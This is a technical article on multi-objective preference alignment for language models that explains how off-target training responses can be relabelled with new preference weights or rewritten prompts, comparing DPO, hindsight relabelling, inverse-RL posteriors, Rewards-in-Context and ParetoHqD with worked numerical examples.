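# Reusing intermediate and off-target model responses as preference training data

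## Preference weights and the responses that miss them

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model to balance conflicting goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Users want different balances, so researchers have begun to train single models that take the desired balance as part of their input. During training, such a model writes many responses, some of which have a different balance from the one in the input. Most training methods learn from each response once and then discard it.

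Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On*, state the balance at the start of the prompt: "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Suppose a user asks which animals one can hunt for fun, and the model lists deer, turkey, duck and rabbit, with a reminder to check local laws and carry a licence. That is a helpful, slightly risky answer to a prompt that called for caution. Lee and colleagues got nearly the same answer from their trained model at equal weights; with all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined to answer. A trainer could treat the response as a failed attempt at 80/20, make such answers less likely, and delete it. Or the trainer could keep the response, relabel it with weights of roughly 50/50, and use it as an example of a balanced answer. The choice depends on the response's scores and on how reusing it affects the model.

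### Reward vectors, weights and the Pareto front

A reward model is a separate network that scores a response for one quality, usually after training on human judgements. With $K$ objectives, the reward vector of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the list of its scores:

$$r(x,y) = [r_1(x,y), \dots, r_K(x,y)]$$

The preference weights $w = [w_1, \dots, w_K]$ are non-negative numbers that sum to one, and $w_k$ sets how much objective $k$ counts. The weights a model receives when it writes a response are the requested weights. The usual way to combine scores and weights is the weighted sum:

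$$w \cdot r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

In an invented example for the hunting question, the list of animals scores (0.4, 0.9), with harmlessness first, and a refusal scores (0.9, 0.1). The refusal wins by 0.74 to 0.50 at weights of (0.8, 0.2), but the list wins by 0.65 to 0.50 at equal weights. The reward vectors stay the same when the weights change. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, ensure this by giving their reward models the user's original prompt without the weights. A trainer can therefore change the weights on a stored response later and recompute its weighted sum without scoring it again.

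A response's reward vector shows the trade-off it achieved, and the response is off-target when that trade-off does not fit the requested weights. Fit is hard to define. A weight of 80% on harmlessness does not mean that the harmlessness score should be four times the helpfulness score, and Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, warn that outcomes may well respond non-linearly to weights. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, use a stricter definition, penalising their model when its average reward vector is too far from the weights themselves.

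The Pareto front is made up of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A language model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible response. Hayes and colleagues write $V^{\pi}$ for the average reward vector of a policy $\pi$. One policy dominates another if its average is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one, and the Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. To trace the front for a language model, Lee and colleagues run it at eleven weight settings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and plot its expected scores. Each point on such a plot describes the model's behaviour over many prompts, so a single response is only one sample of that behaviour. Where the front curves inward, no choice of weights gives the policies there the highest weighted sum.

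Papers in this literature often evaluate a whole set of outcomes by its hypervolume and expected utility. Hypervolume is the volume of the region of score space that the set dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. Expected utility is the average utility that users get from their best outcome in the set, given an assumed distribution of preferences. Neither measure depends on which weights produced which outcome. If a model swapped its responses to 80/20 and 20/80 requests, both measures would stay the same. Lee and colleagues also report the average weighted sum of scores at the weights the model was given, which would change under such a swap.

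To reach many points on the front, Lee and colleagues trained a separate model for each of eleven weight settings, which took 101.94 GPU-hours, while a single model covering all eleven took 8.95. The single model is a preference-conditioned policy, written $\pi(y \mid x, w)$, because its distribution over responses depends on the weights as well as the prompt. The weights are often given to the model as ordinary text. After the sentence with the percentages, Lee and colleagues add a description of each objective and an instruction to favour the higher-weighted one when two conflict. Gupta and colleagues put the name of each objective and its weight into a short system instruction, and He and colleagues place a marker and a number for each objective in front of the prompt. Relabelling a stored response in these formats means editing a few characters.

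### One training step

Each step of Gupta and colleagues' method draws random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and rounds them to one decimal place. The algorithm adds the weights to a prompt, and the current model writes two responses. The reward models score both, and the response with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the preferred one. An update then shifts the model towards the preferred response and away from the other.

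Instead of training on pairs of responses, Lee and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a response more likely when it scores better than expected. Each iteration collects 64 responses, makes four training passes over them, and then discards them. Another eight responses per iteration are used only to adjust the distribution of preference weights, not to train the model.

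Scoring identifies which responses are off-target. Some miss by chance because the model samples its words at random. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, found that responses under different weights overlap substantially in reward. Other misses are more systematic. In a small simulated task where a fisherman can either fish or gather wood, He and colleagues trained agents separately on nine weightings from 10/90 to 90/10. When they trained on the weighted sum, one of the two rewards dominated, and the outcomes did not spread out in line with the weights. A weighted sum can favour specialising in whichever activity earns more reward, even when the weights describe a mixture. An off-target response therefore does not necessarily mean that training is incomplete.

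A response becomes intermediate when the model's parameters are updated, because it then comes from an earlier version of the model. This is separate from whether the response is off-target. A refusal written early in training under 80/20 weights may be intermediate but still on target. The list of animals came from the current model, so it is only off-target for now, but it will also be intermediate after the next update. Relabelling can fix a response's mismatch with the weights, but an intermediate response still comes from an earlier model.

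### The DPO loss and where its pairs come from

The update in the method of Gupta and colleagues uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. They start from a common training goal: earn a high reward without drifting far from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For the policy $\pi$ that best meets this goal, the reward satisfies

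$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $r$ is a single score and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. A standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability of preferring one response to another a function of the difference between their rewards. In that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only a pair of responses and the two models' probabilities for them:

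$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$; $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one; $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1; $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi_\theta$ close to the reference model; and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the stored pairs. Each update raises the probability of $y^+$ and lowers that of $y^-$, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

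In the multi-objective version, the prompt $x$ includes the weights. They affect the loss through both the prompt and the weighted sum that decides which response is preferred. Lee and colleagues point out that the loss uses only the order of the two responses, not the size of the gap between them. In the hunting example, changing the weights from 80/20 to equal would swap $y^+$ and $y^-$.

Data are on-policy when the current model wrote them under the prompt and preference weights it is now training on. Data from a different model version, prompt or set of preference weights are off-policy. In the original DPO recipe, the reference model writes all the pairs before training starts, so *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) classes DPO as off-policy. Gupta and colleagues sample fresh pairs at every step, which makes their data on-policy. Relabelling makes on-policy data off-policy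 even if the model has not changed. For example, the list of animals the model wrote for an 80/20 prompt becomes off-policy when it is relabelled with a 50/50 prompt.

Papers use the term "on-policy" differently. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a paper on hallucination, counts a response as on-policy whenever the reference model gives it more than a negligible probability. Many old or relabelled responses would pass that test. The paper's reason for the threshold is that when $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is close to zero, the ratio in the loss explodes and the gradient vanishes. This explanation is incomplete when training starts from the reference model itself, because every ratio is then one and the problem can arise only as the trained model moves away from the reference.

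*CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference tuning across languages, gives some direct evidence that the origin of the pairs matters. EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points over its baseline from DPO on pairs written by another model, aya-3B, and often gained nothing. DPO on its own responses beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. Responses from an earlier version of the same model presumably differ less from its current ones than another model's do, so this result is only a reason for caution about reuse.

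### Relabelling a missed goal

The idea of rewriting the target to match the outcome comes from robotics. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm on tasks where the only feedback was whether it had reached its goal. In one task, the arm must hit a puck so it slides along a slippery table and stops at a target beyond the arm's reach. The reward is −1 at every moment the puck is away from the target and 0 when it is at the target. Early in training, the puck rarely stops at the target, so nearly every reward is −1 and the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from.

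Hindsight experience replay stores such an attempt twice in the replay buffer, the store of past actions used in later training. One copy keeps the original target, while the other replaces it with the spot where the puck came to rest and recomputes the rewards, so it becomes a successful demonstration of sending a puck there. The second copy is accurate because the target affects how the arm moves but not how the puck slides. The learning algorithm must tolerate off-policy data, since the arm chose its movements while aiming at another target. Because the policy takes the target as an input, practice on accidental targets carries over to the intended ones.

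Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the technique on three robot-arm tasks: pushing, sliding, and picking up and placing. The learning algorithm failed at all three without it and learned all three almost perfectly with it. The best variant added four or eight extra goals to each stored movement, using goals reached later in the same attempt. Performance fell with more than eight because too small a share of the stored movements still had their original goal.

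The analogy between relabeling goals and relabeling preference weights is imperfect. In multi-objective control, the buffer stores the weights with the state, the action and the reward vector, and *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies replacing those weights as one would replace a target. Andrychowicz and colleagues assume a rule that turns any outcome into a goal it satisfies, and for a puck the rule is trivial because the goal is wherever the puck lies. A reward vector does not determine one set of weights in the same way. With the invented scores above, the list of animals beats the refusal at every harmlessness weight below about 0.62, and any of those weights could serve as its new label. Relabeling is also less needed here, since an off-target response still comes with a full set of scores, whereas every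 missed shot earns the same −1.

In *Meta-Aligner* (April 2026), Xu, Liu and colleagues nonetheless argue that training responses "inherently embody valid preference trade-offs" even when they deviate from the target, and that methods that hold the model to fixed weights discard "valuable intermediate information". This claim motivates their method, MEAL, which adjusts the weights and the model together. By "intermediate" they mean what a response reveals about preferences on the way to the target, regardless of when the response was generated. The claim depends on what counts as "valid". A response that scores badly on both helpfulness and harmlessness also strikes some balance between them, but few trainers would want to present it as the right answer for a user who asked for that balance.

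## What a scored response says about trade-offs

Some off-target responses show a trade-off worth keeping, and others are just poor. To tell which kind a response is, we need its scores and something to compare those scores with. Suppose a model writes four responses to one prompt, and one reward model scores each response for helpfulness while another scores it for harmlessness. The numbers below are invented. Helpfulness is now listed first, with weight $w$, and harmlessness has weight $1-w$.

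| Response | Helpful | Harmless | Weighted sum | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | $0.2 + 0.7w$ | $w$ is above 0.625 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | $0.7 - 0.1w$ | $w$ is between 0.25 and 0.625 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | $0.8 - 0.5w$ | $w$ is below 0.25 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | $0.5 - 0.1w$ | never |

### The weights at which a response is best

Each weighted sum is a straight line in $w$, so the two scores determine a response's value under every weighting. The lines for B and C cross at 0.25, and those for A and B cross at 0.625. Suppose the model wrote C for a request at $w = 0.8$. C scores 0.40 there, the lowest of the four, and a method that uses only the requested weights would make it less likely. At $w = 0.1$, C scores 0.75, the highest of the four.

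D has no such second use because B beats it on both scores. D's weighted score is 0.2 below B's at every weight, so D is dominated in the same sense as a policy that falls short of the Pareto front. But D beats C at $w = 0.8$, by 0.42 to 0.40, so a trainer who had sampled only C and D would mark D as preferred at that weight.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the same geometry for whole policies. The highest line at each weight gives the best available value, and the highest parts of the lines form a convex curve made of straight segments. Hayes and colleagues call the set of policies that are best at some weight the convex hull. A convex coverage set is a subset of the hull that still contains a best policy for every weight. In the example, the hull and the coverage set both consist of A, B and C.

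A response may not be best at any weight, even if no other response dominates it. Add a fifth response, E, with scores of (0.7, 0.5). It is more helpful than B and more harmless than A, and no other response beats it on both scores. Yet at every weight, either A or B has a higher weighted sum than E. The margin is smallest at $w = 0.625$, where it is 0.0125. The survey describes a mine owner who prefers a site with some of two minerals to richer sites that each have only one. If the mixed site is poor enough, no weighted sum can express that preference.

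Randomising between policies can make up for this on average. A model that gave B two-thirds of the time and A otherwise would average (0.7, 0.53), which is better than E. But each user would still get either A or B, and according to the survey, randomising may be inappropriate in some settings, such as choosing a patient's treatment. A relabelling rule that keeps only responses that are best at some weight would discard E, even though a user who wants a moderate answer might like it most.

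In practice, one policy can serve a wide range of weights well. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of language models that come close to the best achievable result at every weighting. Because the curve of best values is convex, the best value at a weight between two others cannot lie above the straight line joining the best values at those two. If a model they already had came close enough to that line, they did not train another. On a task with four reward dimensions, they trained 11 or 12 models to cover a grid of 14,911 weightings within their chosen tolerance, then kept five.

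They also found that evenly spaced weights need not give evenly spaced behaviour. For the prompt "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?", weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) gave nearly identical responses, while weights of roughly (0.70, 0.30) gave a response different from those at either extreme. Because a range of weights can give nearly the same response, any single weight attached to a stored response is a choice from that range.

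### Why the balance of the scores is not a weight

The simplest way to choose the weight is to divide each of a response's scores by their sum. This gives C a helpfulness weight of 0.3/1.1, or 0.27. But C is the best response only when that weight is below 0.25. At 0.27, B scores 0.673 and C scores 0.664, so relabelling C this way would teach the model to give the second-best answer. The same rule gives D a weight of 0.44, although D isn't the best response at any weight.

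The rule puts A (0.82) and B (0.46) inside their own ranges only because of where the zero of each scale happens to be. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score raises all four weighted sums by the same amount, $1-w$, at any given $w$, so no ranking changes. But it lowers A's label from 0.82 to 0.9/2.1, or 0.43, a weight at which B is the better response.

Reward models also have no fixed zero point. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions imply the same human preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They note that earlier work shifted rewards to average zero for each prompt. If a trainer did that here by subtracting 0.55 from every score, A would become (0.35, −0.35) and C would become (−0.25, 0.25). Both sums are zero, so the rule would give no label, while D would get 0.75.

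Other formulas based on the scores of one response have the same problem. Xu and colleagues use a softmax of the scores as the label, which also changes when one scale shifts. In control tasks, where costs are negative, the usual rule first sets negative entries to zero, so it can never put weight on a cost.

The weights on two objectives determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other. A single response's reward vector doesn't show such a trade-off, but a comparison of two responses does. Choosing C over B gives up 0.3 of helpfulness for 0.1 of harmlessness, which is worthwhile only if harmlessness counts at least three times as much as helpfulness, or $w \le 0.25$, where $w$ is the weight on helpfulness.

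*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* also objects to such labels because an agent optimising for the new weights from the start might not have produced the behaviour now stored under them.

### A label from inverse reinforcement learning

That objection suggests a better rule, based on how likely a model trained for each weighting would be to write the response. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same reasoning to infer which reward function an observed behaviour was meant to maximise. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020) showed in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* that, by their measure, the best way to relabel past attempts is to treat each one as evidence about its task. For a language model with several objectives, the task is the list of weights on those objectives.

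The derivation starts from the policy that earns a high weighted sum while staying close to the reference model. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) writes it out for a combination of rewards. With $w$ standing again for the full list of weights, it is

$$\pi^*_w(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(w \cdot r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_w(x)}$$

$$Z_w(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(w \cdot r(x,y')/\beta\big)$$

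The sum runs over every possible response $y'$. The normaliser $Z_w(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is large for weights under which the reference model already scores well.

Now let $p(w)$ be the probability of each list of weights before anyone sees the response. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of the response under those weights, $\pi^*_w(y \mid x)$. If the reference model does not see the weights, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same for all of them and drops out:

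$$q(w \mid x, y) \;\propto\; p(w)\, \frac{\exp\!\big(w \cdot r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_w(x)}$$

This posterior assigns a probability to each possible label. Eysenbach and colleagues derive the same expression for the movements of simulated robots, without a reference model and with $\beta$ equal to one.

The normaliser cancels in DPO because DPO compares two responses under the same prompt and weights. Relabelling compares different weights for the same response, so $Z_w$ has to stay. Without it, the exponent is just the weighted sum, which is linear in $w$ and therefore highest at one end of the range. Every response's most probable label would put all the weight on the objective where that response scored higher. B would be labelled as an answer for users who care only about harmlessness, although C serves them better. Drawing labels at random from the distribution would reduce this bias but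 not remove it.

To see the difference for B, suppose that the four original responses are the only possible ones, that the reference model gives each a probability of one quarter, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Take six helpfulness weights as equally likely beforehand. At a weight of 0.4, the weighted sums of A, B, C and D are 0.48, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.46. Dividing by 0.1 and exponentiating gives 122, 735, 403 and 99, so the best policy writes B with probability 735/1,360, or 0.54. Repeating this at each weight and rescaling the results to sum to one gives B's posterior:

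| Helpfulness weight | Probability that the best policy writes B | Posterior for B | Posterior without $Z_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With the normaliser, the most probable label is 0.4, inside the range where B is best. On a finer grid, the peak is at about 0.44. At that weight, the best policy's average gap between helpfulness and harmlessness equals B's gap of −0.1. Dividing B's scores by their sum gave a similar label, 0.46, but adding 1 to every harmlessness score would lower that label to 0.26. The same shift would leave the posterior unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and $Z_w$ by the same factor.

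As $\beta$ shrinks, the best policy writes the top-scoring response almost every time. B's posterior then becomes flat over B's range in the first table, 0.25 to 0.625, and falls to zero outside it.

But the method has a serious flaw, because it gives D exactly the same posterior as B. D's weighted sum is 0.2 lower than B's at every weighting, and this constant difference disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. With two objectives, the label depends only on the difference between a response's two scores, which is the same for B and D. The posterior indicates which weights best explain a response, given that the model wrote it. It doesn't measure whether the response is good, so a trainer has to check that separately, for instance by comparing D with B at the new weights.

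How much this matters depends on the training method. A reinforcement learning algorithm still receives D's low reward under its new label, but a method that imitates relabelled responses would copy D as readily as B.

Goal relabelling, as in hindsight experience replay, is a special case. Eysenbach and colleagues define the reward as zero if an attempt ends at its goal and minus infinity if it ends anywhere else. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so every goal except the one reached has a posterior probability of zero. The normaliser and the size of the rewards cannot change this result, so the robotics work could ignore both. Both can affect the posterior over preference weights, because every weighting gives every response a finite reward.

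### Tests with weighted rewards

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the posterior on two tasks with linear reward functions, which are weighted sums of several features. In one, a simulated two-legged walker's reward depended on its torso height, speed, foot position and the size of its control signals. The weights varied from −1 to 1, except that the weight on control signals was never positive. The agent learned faster with inverse reinforcement learning labels than with random labels or no relabelling. They also report faster learning on two other families of tasks, and clearly higher final reward on two of the three families.

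The other linear task was imitation. The researchers collected 1,000 demonstrations from a trained four-legged robot that had to run in different directions, discarded the labels giving each target direction, and inferred them from the movements. A policy trained on the inferred labels earned far more reward than one trained without labels, which did no better than random. However, the demonstrations were already competent, so the problem of responses like D did not arise. Unlike helpfulness and harmlessness, the directions are also presumably about equally easy to achieve, which would make the normaliser nearly the same for each.

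A different experiment did test the normaliser. A simulated cheetah had to run at various target speeds, and the researchers added a constant bonus to the reward for one of them. The bonus had no effect when they used the normaliser, but without it, a disproportionate share of the demonstrations got that speed as their label, and the policy trained to imitate them performed badly.

According to their theory, labels drawn from the posterior bring the stored data at least as close to the ideal combination of tasks and behaviour as the original labels did, because keeping the original labels is one of the options. This guarantee covers only the data, and an algorithm that learns from the data can still do worse. In practice, relabelling all the samples drawn from the replay buffer often led to worse learning than relabelling none, so the researchers relabelled half in their reinforcement learning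 experiments. They suggest that the original labels supply useful examples of failure. Random labels were also surprisingly competitive once the number of training updates had been tuned, so part of the benefit may come simply from reusing data.

*Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) uses a similar method based on counting. For each candidate task, it computes the share of past attempts that the new attempt would beat, then chooses the task where that share is highest. In the four-response example, B beats all three others between 0.25 and 0.625 and only two of them elsewhere, so the count recovers B's range without a $\beta$ or a sum over all responses. D never beats more than one, so the count shows that D is a poor response, which the posterior does not. The published method still gives every attempt a label, even a poor one.

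The paper's lower-compute variant subtracts the value that the current policy expects to earn on each task. This works only if the expected value comes from a policy that adapts to the weights. Subtracting the average of a fixed pool from B's weighted sum would leave another straight line, so the label would again fall at a corner, with all the weight on one objective.

Li and colleagues also tested whether such labels recover the original request. They trained a policy to move a point to a goal while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its energy use, ran it on 1,000 random tasks, and had each rule pick a label from 100 candidates. The counting rule came fairly close to the true energy weight, with some noise. The variant that needs less computation was slightly more precise but failed when the energy weight was large. Choosing the task with the highest raw reward did poorly. In a separate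 test, with a cheetah whose reward combined speed, rotation, height and energy, both of their rules led to faster learning and better final performance than random labels or no relabeling.

These results are good evidence against labelling by raw reward. The evidence is weaker for language models, because the accuracy test used a fully trained policy whose behaviour already matched its requests, while the responses that most need new labels come from models that still miss their targets. Some of the weights in these control tasks could also be negative, which makes the tasks easier to tell apart, since an agent running backwards is clearly not trying to run forwards. By contrast, helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.5 might produce almost the same text.

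### What can change the label

Because the normaliser covers all possible responses, *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls computing it exactly "nearly impossible". A trainer has to estimate it from a sample. Eysenbach and colleagues estimated it from the other items in a training batch of 32. With a language model, the normaliser depends on the prompt, so the trainer needs several responses to the same prompt. If the current model wrote those responses instead of the reference model, the trainer also has to correct the estimate for the difference between the two models.

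A response's most probable label can depend on which other responses are in the pool. Removing C makes B the best response at every weight below 0.625 and moves B's most probable label on the six-weight grid from 0.4 to 0. A response can get an intermediate label only if its prompt has at least three responses. With two, as in the method of Gupta and colleagues, the probability of choosing either one rises steadily with $w$, falls steadily, or stays flat, so the posterior cannot peak at an intermediate weight.

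Adding the same constant to every harmlessness score doesn't change the posterior, but multiplying the scores does. Doubling them moves the range where B is best from 0.25–0.625 to about 0.40–0.77. The overall scale of the scores also matters. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 has the same effect as dividing every score by ten, and it leaves each of the six weights with a probability of 0.16 or 0.17, so the label is almost random. Helpfulness and harmlessness have no natural common unit, so two trainers with equally accurate reward models could attach different weights to the same response.

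Small errors in the scores can also change the ranges. If B's true harmlessness score is 0.8 rather than 0.7, B matches C on harmlessness and beats it on helpfulness, so C is dominated.

Real errors can be much larger than that. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models, built from two families of small language models, on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. The models trained only on harmlessness data nearly always favoured a refusal. On comparisons from the test set XSTest, they were right 98.7% of the time when a refusal was the correct response, but only 5.8% of the time when the request should have been answered. A trainer who scored responses with these models would give many safe, useful answers a low harmlessness score, then relabel them as suitable mainly for users who put little weight on harmlessness.

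The helpfulness-only models did badly on adversarial tests with responses that look helpful but fail to follow the instruction. They picked the right response in only 21% to 41% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on both kinds of data did not solve this, and the combined models often did worse than the specialised ones. Even when the combined models ranked two responses correctly, their scores were closer to zero. If one objective in the reward vector used such a compressed score, it would have too little influence on the label.

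Better scores would still describe only the responses that the model wrote. Suppose it could have written a response with scores of (0.75, 0.6) but never did. At equal weights that response would score 0.675, ahead of B's 0.65. But B is the best of the original four at equal weights, so a trainer who relabels it that way will train the model towards B. The proof by Eysenbach and colleagues has the same limit, since it takes the stored behaviour as given and improves only the labels. Finding the missing response requires more sampling, perhaps under different weights or with a different prompt.

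## Rewriting the prompt to fit the response

Preference weights describe a balance, so a trainer can't use them to record that a response is poor. As a result, response D got the same label as the better response B. A trainer can instead rewrite the prompt to describe a mediocre answer, leave out a requirement that the response missed, or ask for the fault itself. The response stays the same, and the model trains on it as if someone had asked for it.

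### Relabelling failures in words

Hindsight experience replay can use the spot where the puck stopped as the new target. When the target is an instruction in words, something has to write the new instruction, and *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) trained a second network to do so. The agent moved around a simulated grid of ten objects, following instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball", and earned a reward only for picking up a matching object. Each success gave the second network an example of a final scene paired with a correct instruction. After 1,000 successes, the network began writing new instructions for the failed attempts.

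At that point it got the whole instruction right only about 18% of the time. The agent's success rate still started to climb, and it came close to that of an agent whose failures always got perfect descriptions. Without relabelling, the agent stayed near random. In a separate test, the researchers gave each attribute in the perfect descriptions, such as colour or size, a 50% chance of being wrong, and the agent still performed 80% as well as with clean descriptions. These results suggest that rough relabelling is much better than none when real successes are very rare.

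*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea to language models. Its method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, alternates between sampling and learning. In the sampling phase, the model answers training questions with enough randomness to keep its outputs varied. In the learning phase, a script checks each final answer and writes a new instruction that fits the result, right or wrong. The model then learns, through ordinary supervised training, to produce that output from the new instruction. An extra contrastive loss makes each output more likely under its own instruction than under the others in the batch, and an entropy term keeps the outputs from becoming too similar too early.

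On 12 reasoning tasks from the BigBench collection, FLAN-T5-large averaged 67.7% accuracy when trained with the method, compared with 56.2% for a baseline that imitated only the correct outputs and 34.7% for PPO. Three tasks account for nearly three-quarters of the lead over the imitation baseline. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of relabelling, because the baseline lacked the extra loss terms. On a task about geometric shapes, removing the entropy term cut the method's accuracy from 90.3% to 47.2%, below the baseline's 66.7%.

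### Writing the scores into the prompt

A right-or-wrong check gives the new instruction very little to describe. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, put the whole reward vector into the prompt instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Score every response in an existing dataset on each objective, rescale the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and append them to the prompt, rounded to one decimal place.
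2. Fine-tune the model on all of these examples, good and bad, so that it learns to write responses that fit the scores in the prompt.
3. Have the model write new responses for ambitious targets, with the maximum score on every objective except one and a random score on that one. Score the results, discard those that fall below a threshold on every objective, and fine-tune again on the rest, together with original examples that pass the same filter.
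4. For each user, convert preference weights into target scores and put those in the prompt.

This avoids the problem with D. Its label, (0.4, 0.5), accurately describes a mediocre response, and no formula is needed to weight it. A new response that misses its ambitious target also enters training labeled with the scores it achieved.

The filter in the third step can discard good balanced responses. Suppose the thresholds were 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.75 for harmlessness. The filter would keep A and C, which are each strong on one objective, and discard D. But it would also discard B, the best of the four at moderate weights.

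The fourth step is the hard one, because users have weights and the model expects scores. Yang and colleagues treat the conversion as an optimisation problem: choose the targets with the highest weighted sum, subject to a limit on how large the targets can be together. One version of the limit gives the maximum target on every objective whatever the weights are, so they adjusted it by hand to make the weights matter again. With $N$ objectives, the target for objective $i$ becomes

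$$f_i(w_i) = \begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i \ge 1/N \\ N w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}) + r_i^{\min} & \text{if } w_i < 1/N \end{cases}$$

where $r_i^{\min}$ and $r_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the data. If both objectives run from 0 to 1, weights of (0.8, 0.2) become targets of (1, 0.4), and equal weights become (1, 1), a combination that no training response may have reached. Another version of the limit gives (0.97, 0.24) and (0.71, 0.71) for the same two users. The two versions performed almost identically, which suggests that the model takes the numbers as a rough direction. Both did better than using the weights directly as positions on each scale.

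With Llama-2 7B as the base model, Yang and colleagues' method produced a better Pareto front than either training a separate PPO model for each weighting of the rewards or averaging the parameters of models trained on single rewards. It took 153.2 GPU-hours with two rounds of new data, compared with 1,477.1 for five separate PPO models.

#### The objection from ParetoHqD

*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this conversion cannot trade objectives off properly. Any objective with more than an equal share of the weight gets the maximum target, so only the smaller weights affect the targets. The argument is weaker for two objectives, because each pair of weights still produces a different pair of targets, but it clearly holds for three. On scales from 0 to 1, weights of (0.50, 0.35, 0.15) and (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) both become (1, 1, 0.45), so two users who rank the first two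 objectives in opposite order would send the model the same prompt.

Their own method does not rewrite prompts. For each weighting, it draws a line in score space from the point with the maximum score on every objective to a compromise point set by the weights. It selects the 100 responses closest to that line, among those on or near the Pareto front, and fine-tunes a separate model on them. A second stage trains each model on 50 more responses generated by first-stage models. Adding a constant to every score on one objective does not change the selection, because the line depends on the lowest and highest scores in the data. It does affect the rule that divides a response's scores by their sum.

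In a test with 11 weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, ParetoHqD reached a hypervolume of 0.75 in 55.87 GPU-hours, while Rewards-in-Context reached 0.63 in 132.47. Gu and colleagues also counted degenerate responses, which they defined as those that had fewer than five words or used the same short phrase more than three times. They flagged 41.88% of the responses from Rewards-in-Context and 7.03% of those from ParetoHqD. The gap is large, although the test is crude and also flagged 18.63% of the responses from the untuned base model.

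Gu and colleagues' ablation shows that nearly all of the improvement came from training on a few good responses. Fine-tuning on the whole dataset gave a rate of 35.74%. Choosing a small training set by distance from the line gave 6.11%, and choosing it by weighted sum gave 6.74%, with both methods limited to the first stage. Gu and colleagues blame weighted sums, which can give the same value to very different responses and so teach the model conflicting patterns, but selecting by weighted sum worked almost as well. Accurate labels in Rewards-in-Context evidently did not stop the model from picking up bad habits from the poor responses it trained on.

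The line did help with coverage. The researchers built a subset of the data in which part of the front curved inward. Selection by distance found training examples in that part, while selection by weighted sum found none. However, this approach requires storing a separate model for each weighting, so it loses the main advantage of a preference-conditioned policy.

### Removing the constraints that a response missed

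Rewards-in-Context learns by imitation, so it can only describe a bad response and train the model to copy it. Reinforcement learning can also push the model away from that response. Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), introduced in *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), does both with the same response. It is for prompts with several constraints, such as a word limit, a format and a tone. Code checks constraints such as length, and a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, checks constraints such as style.

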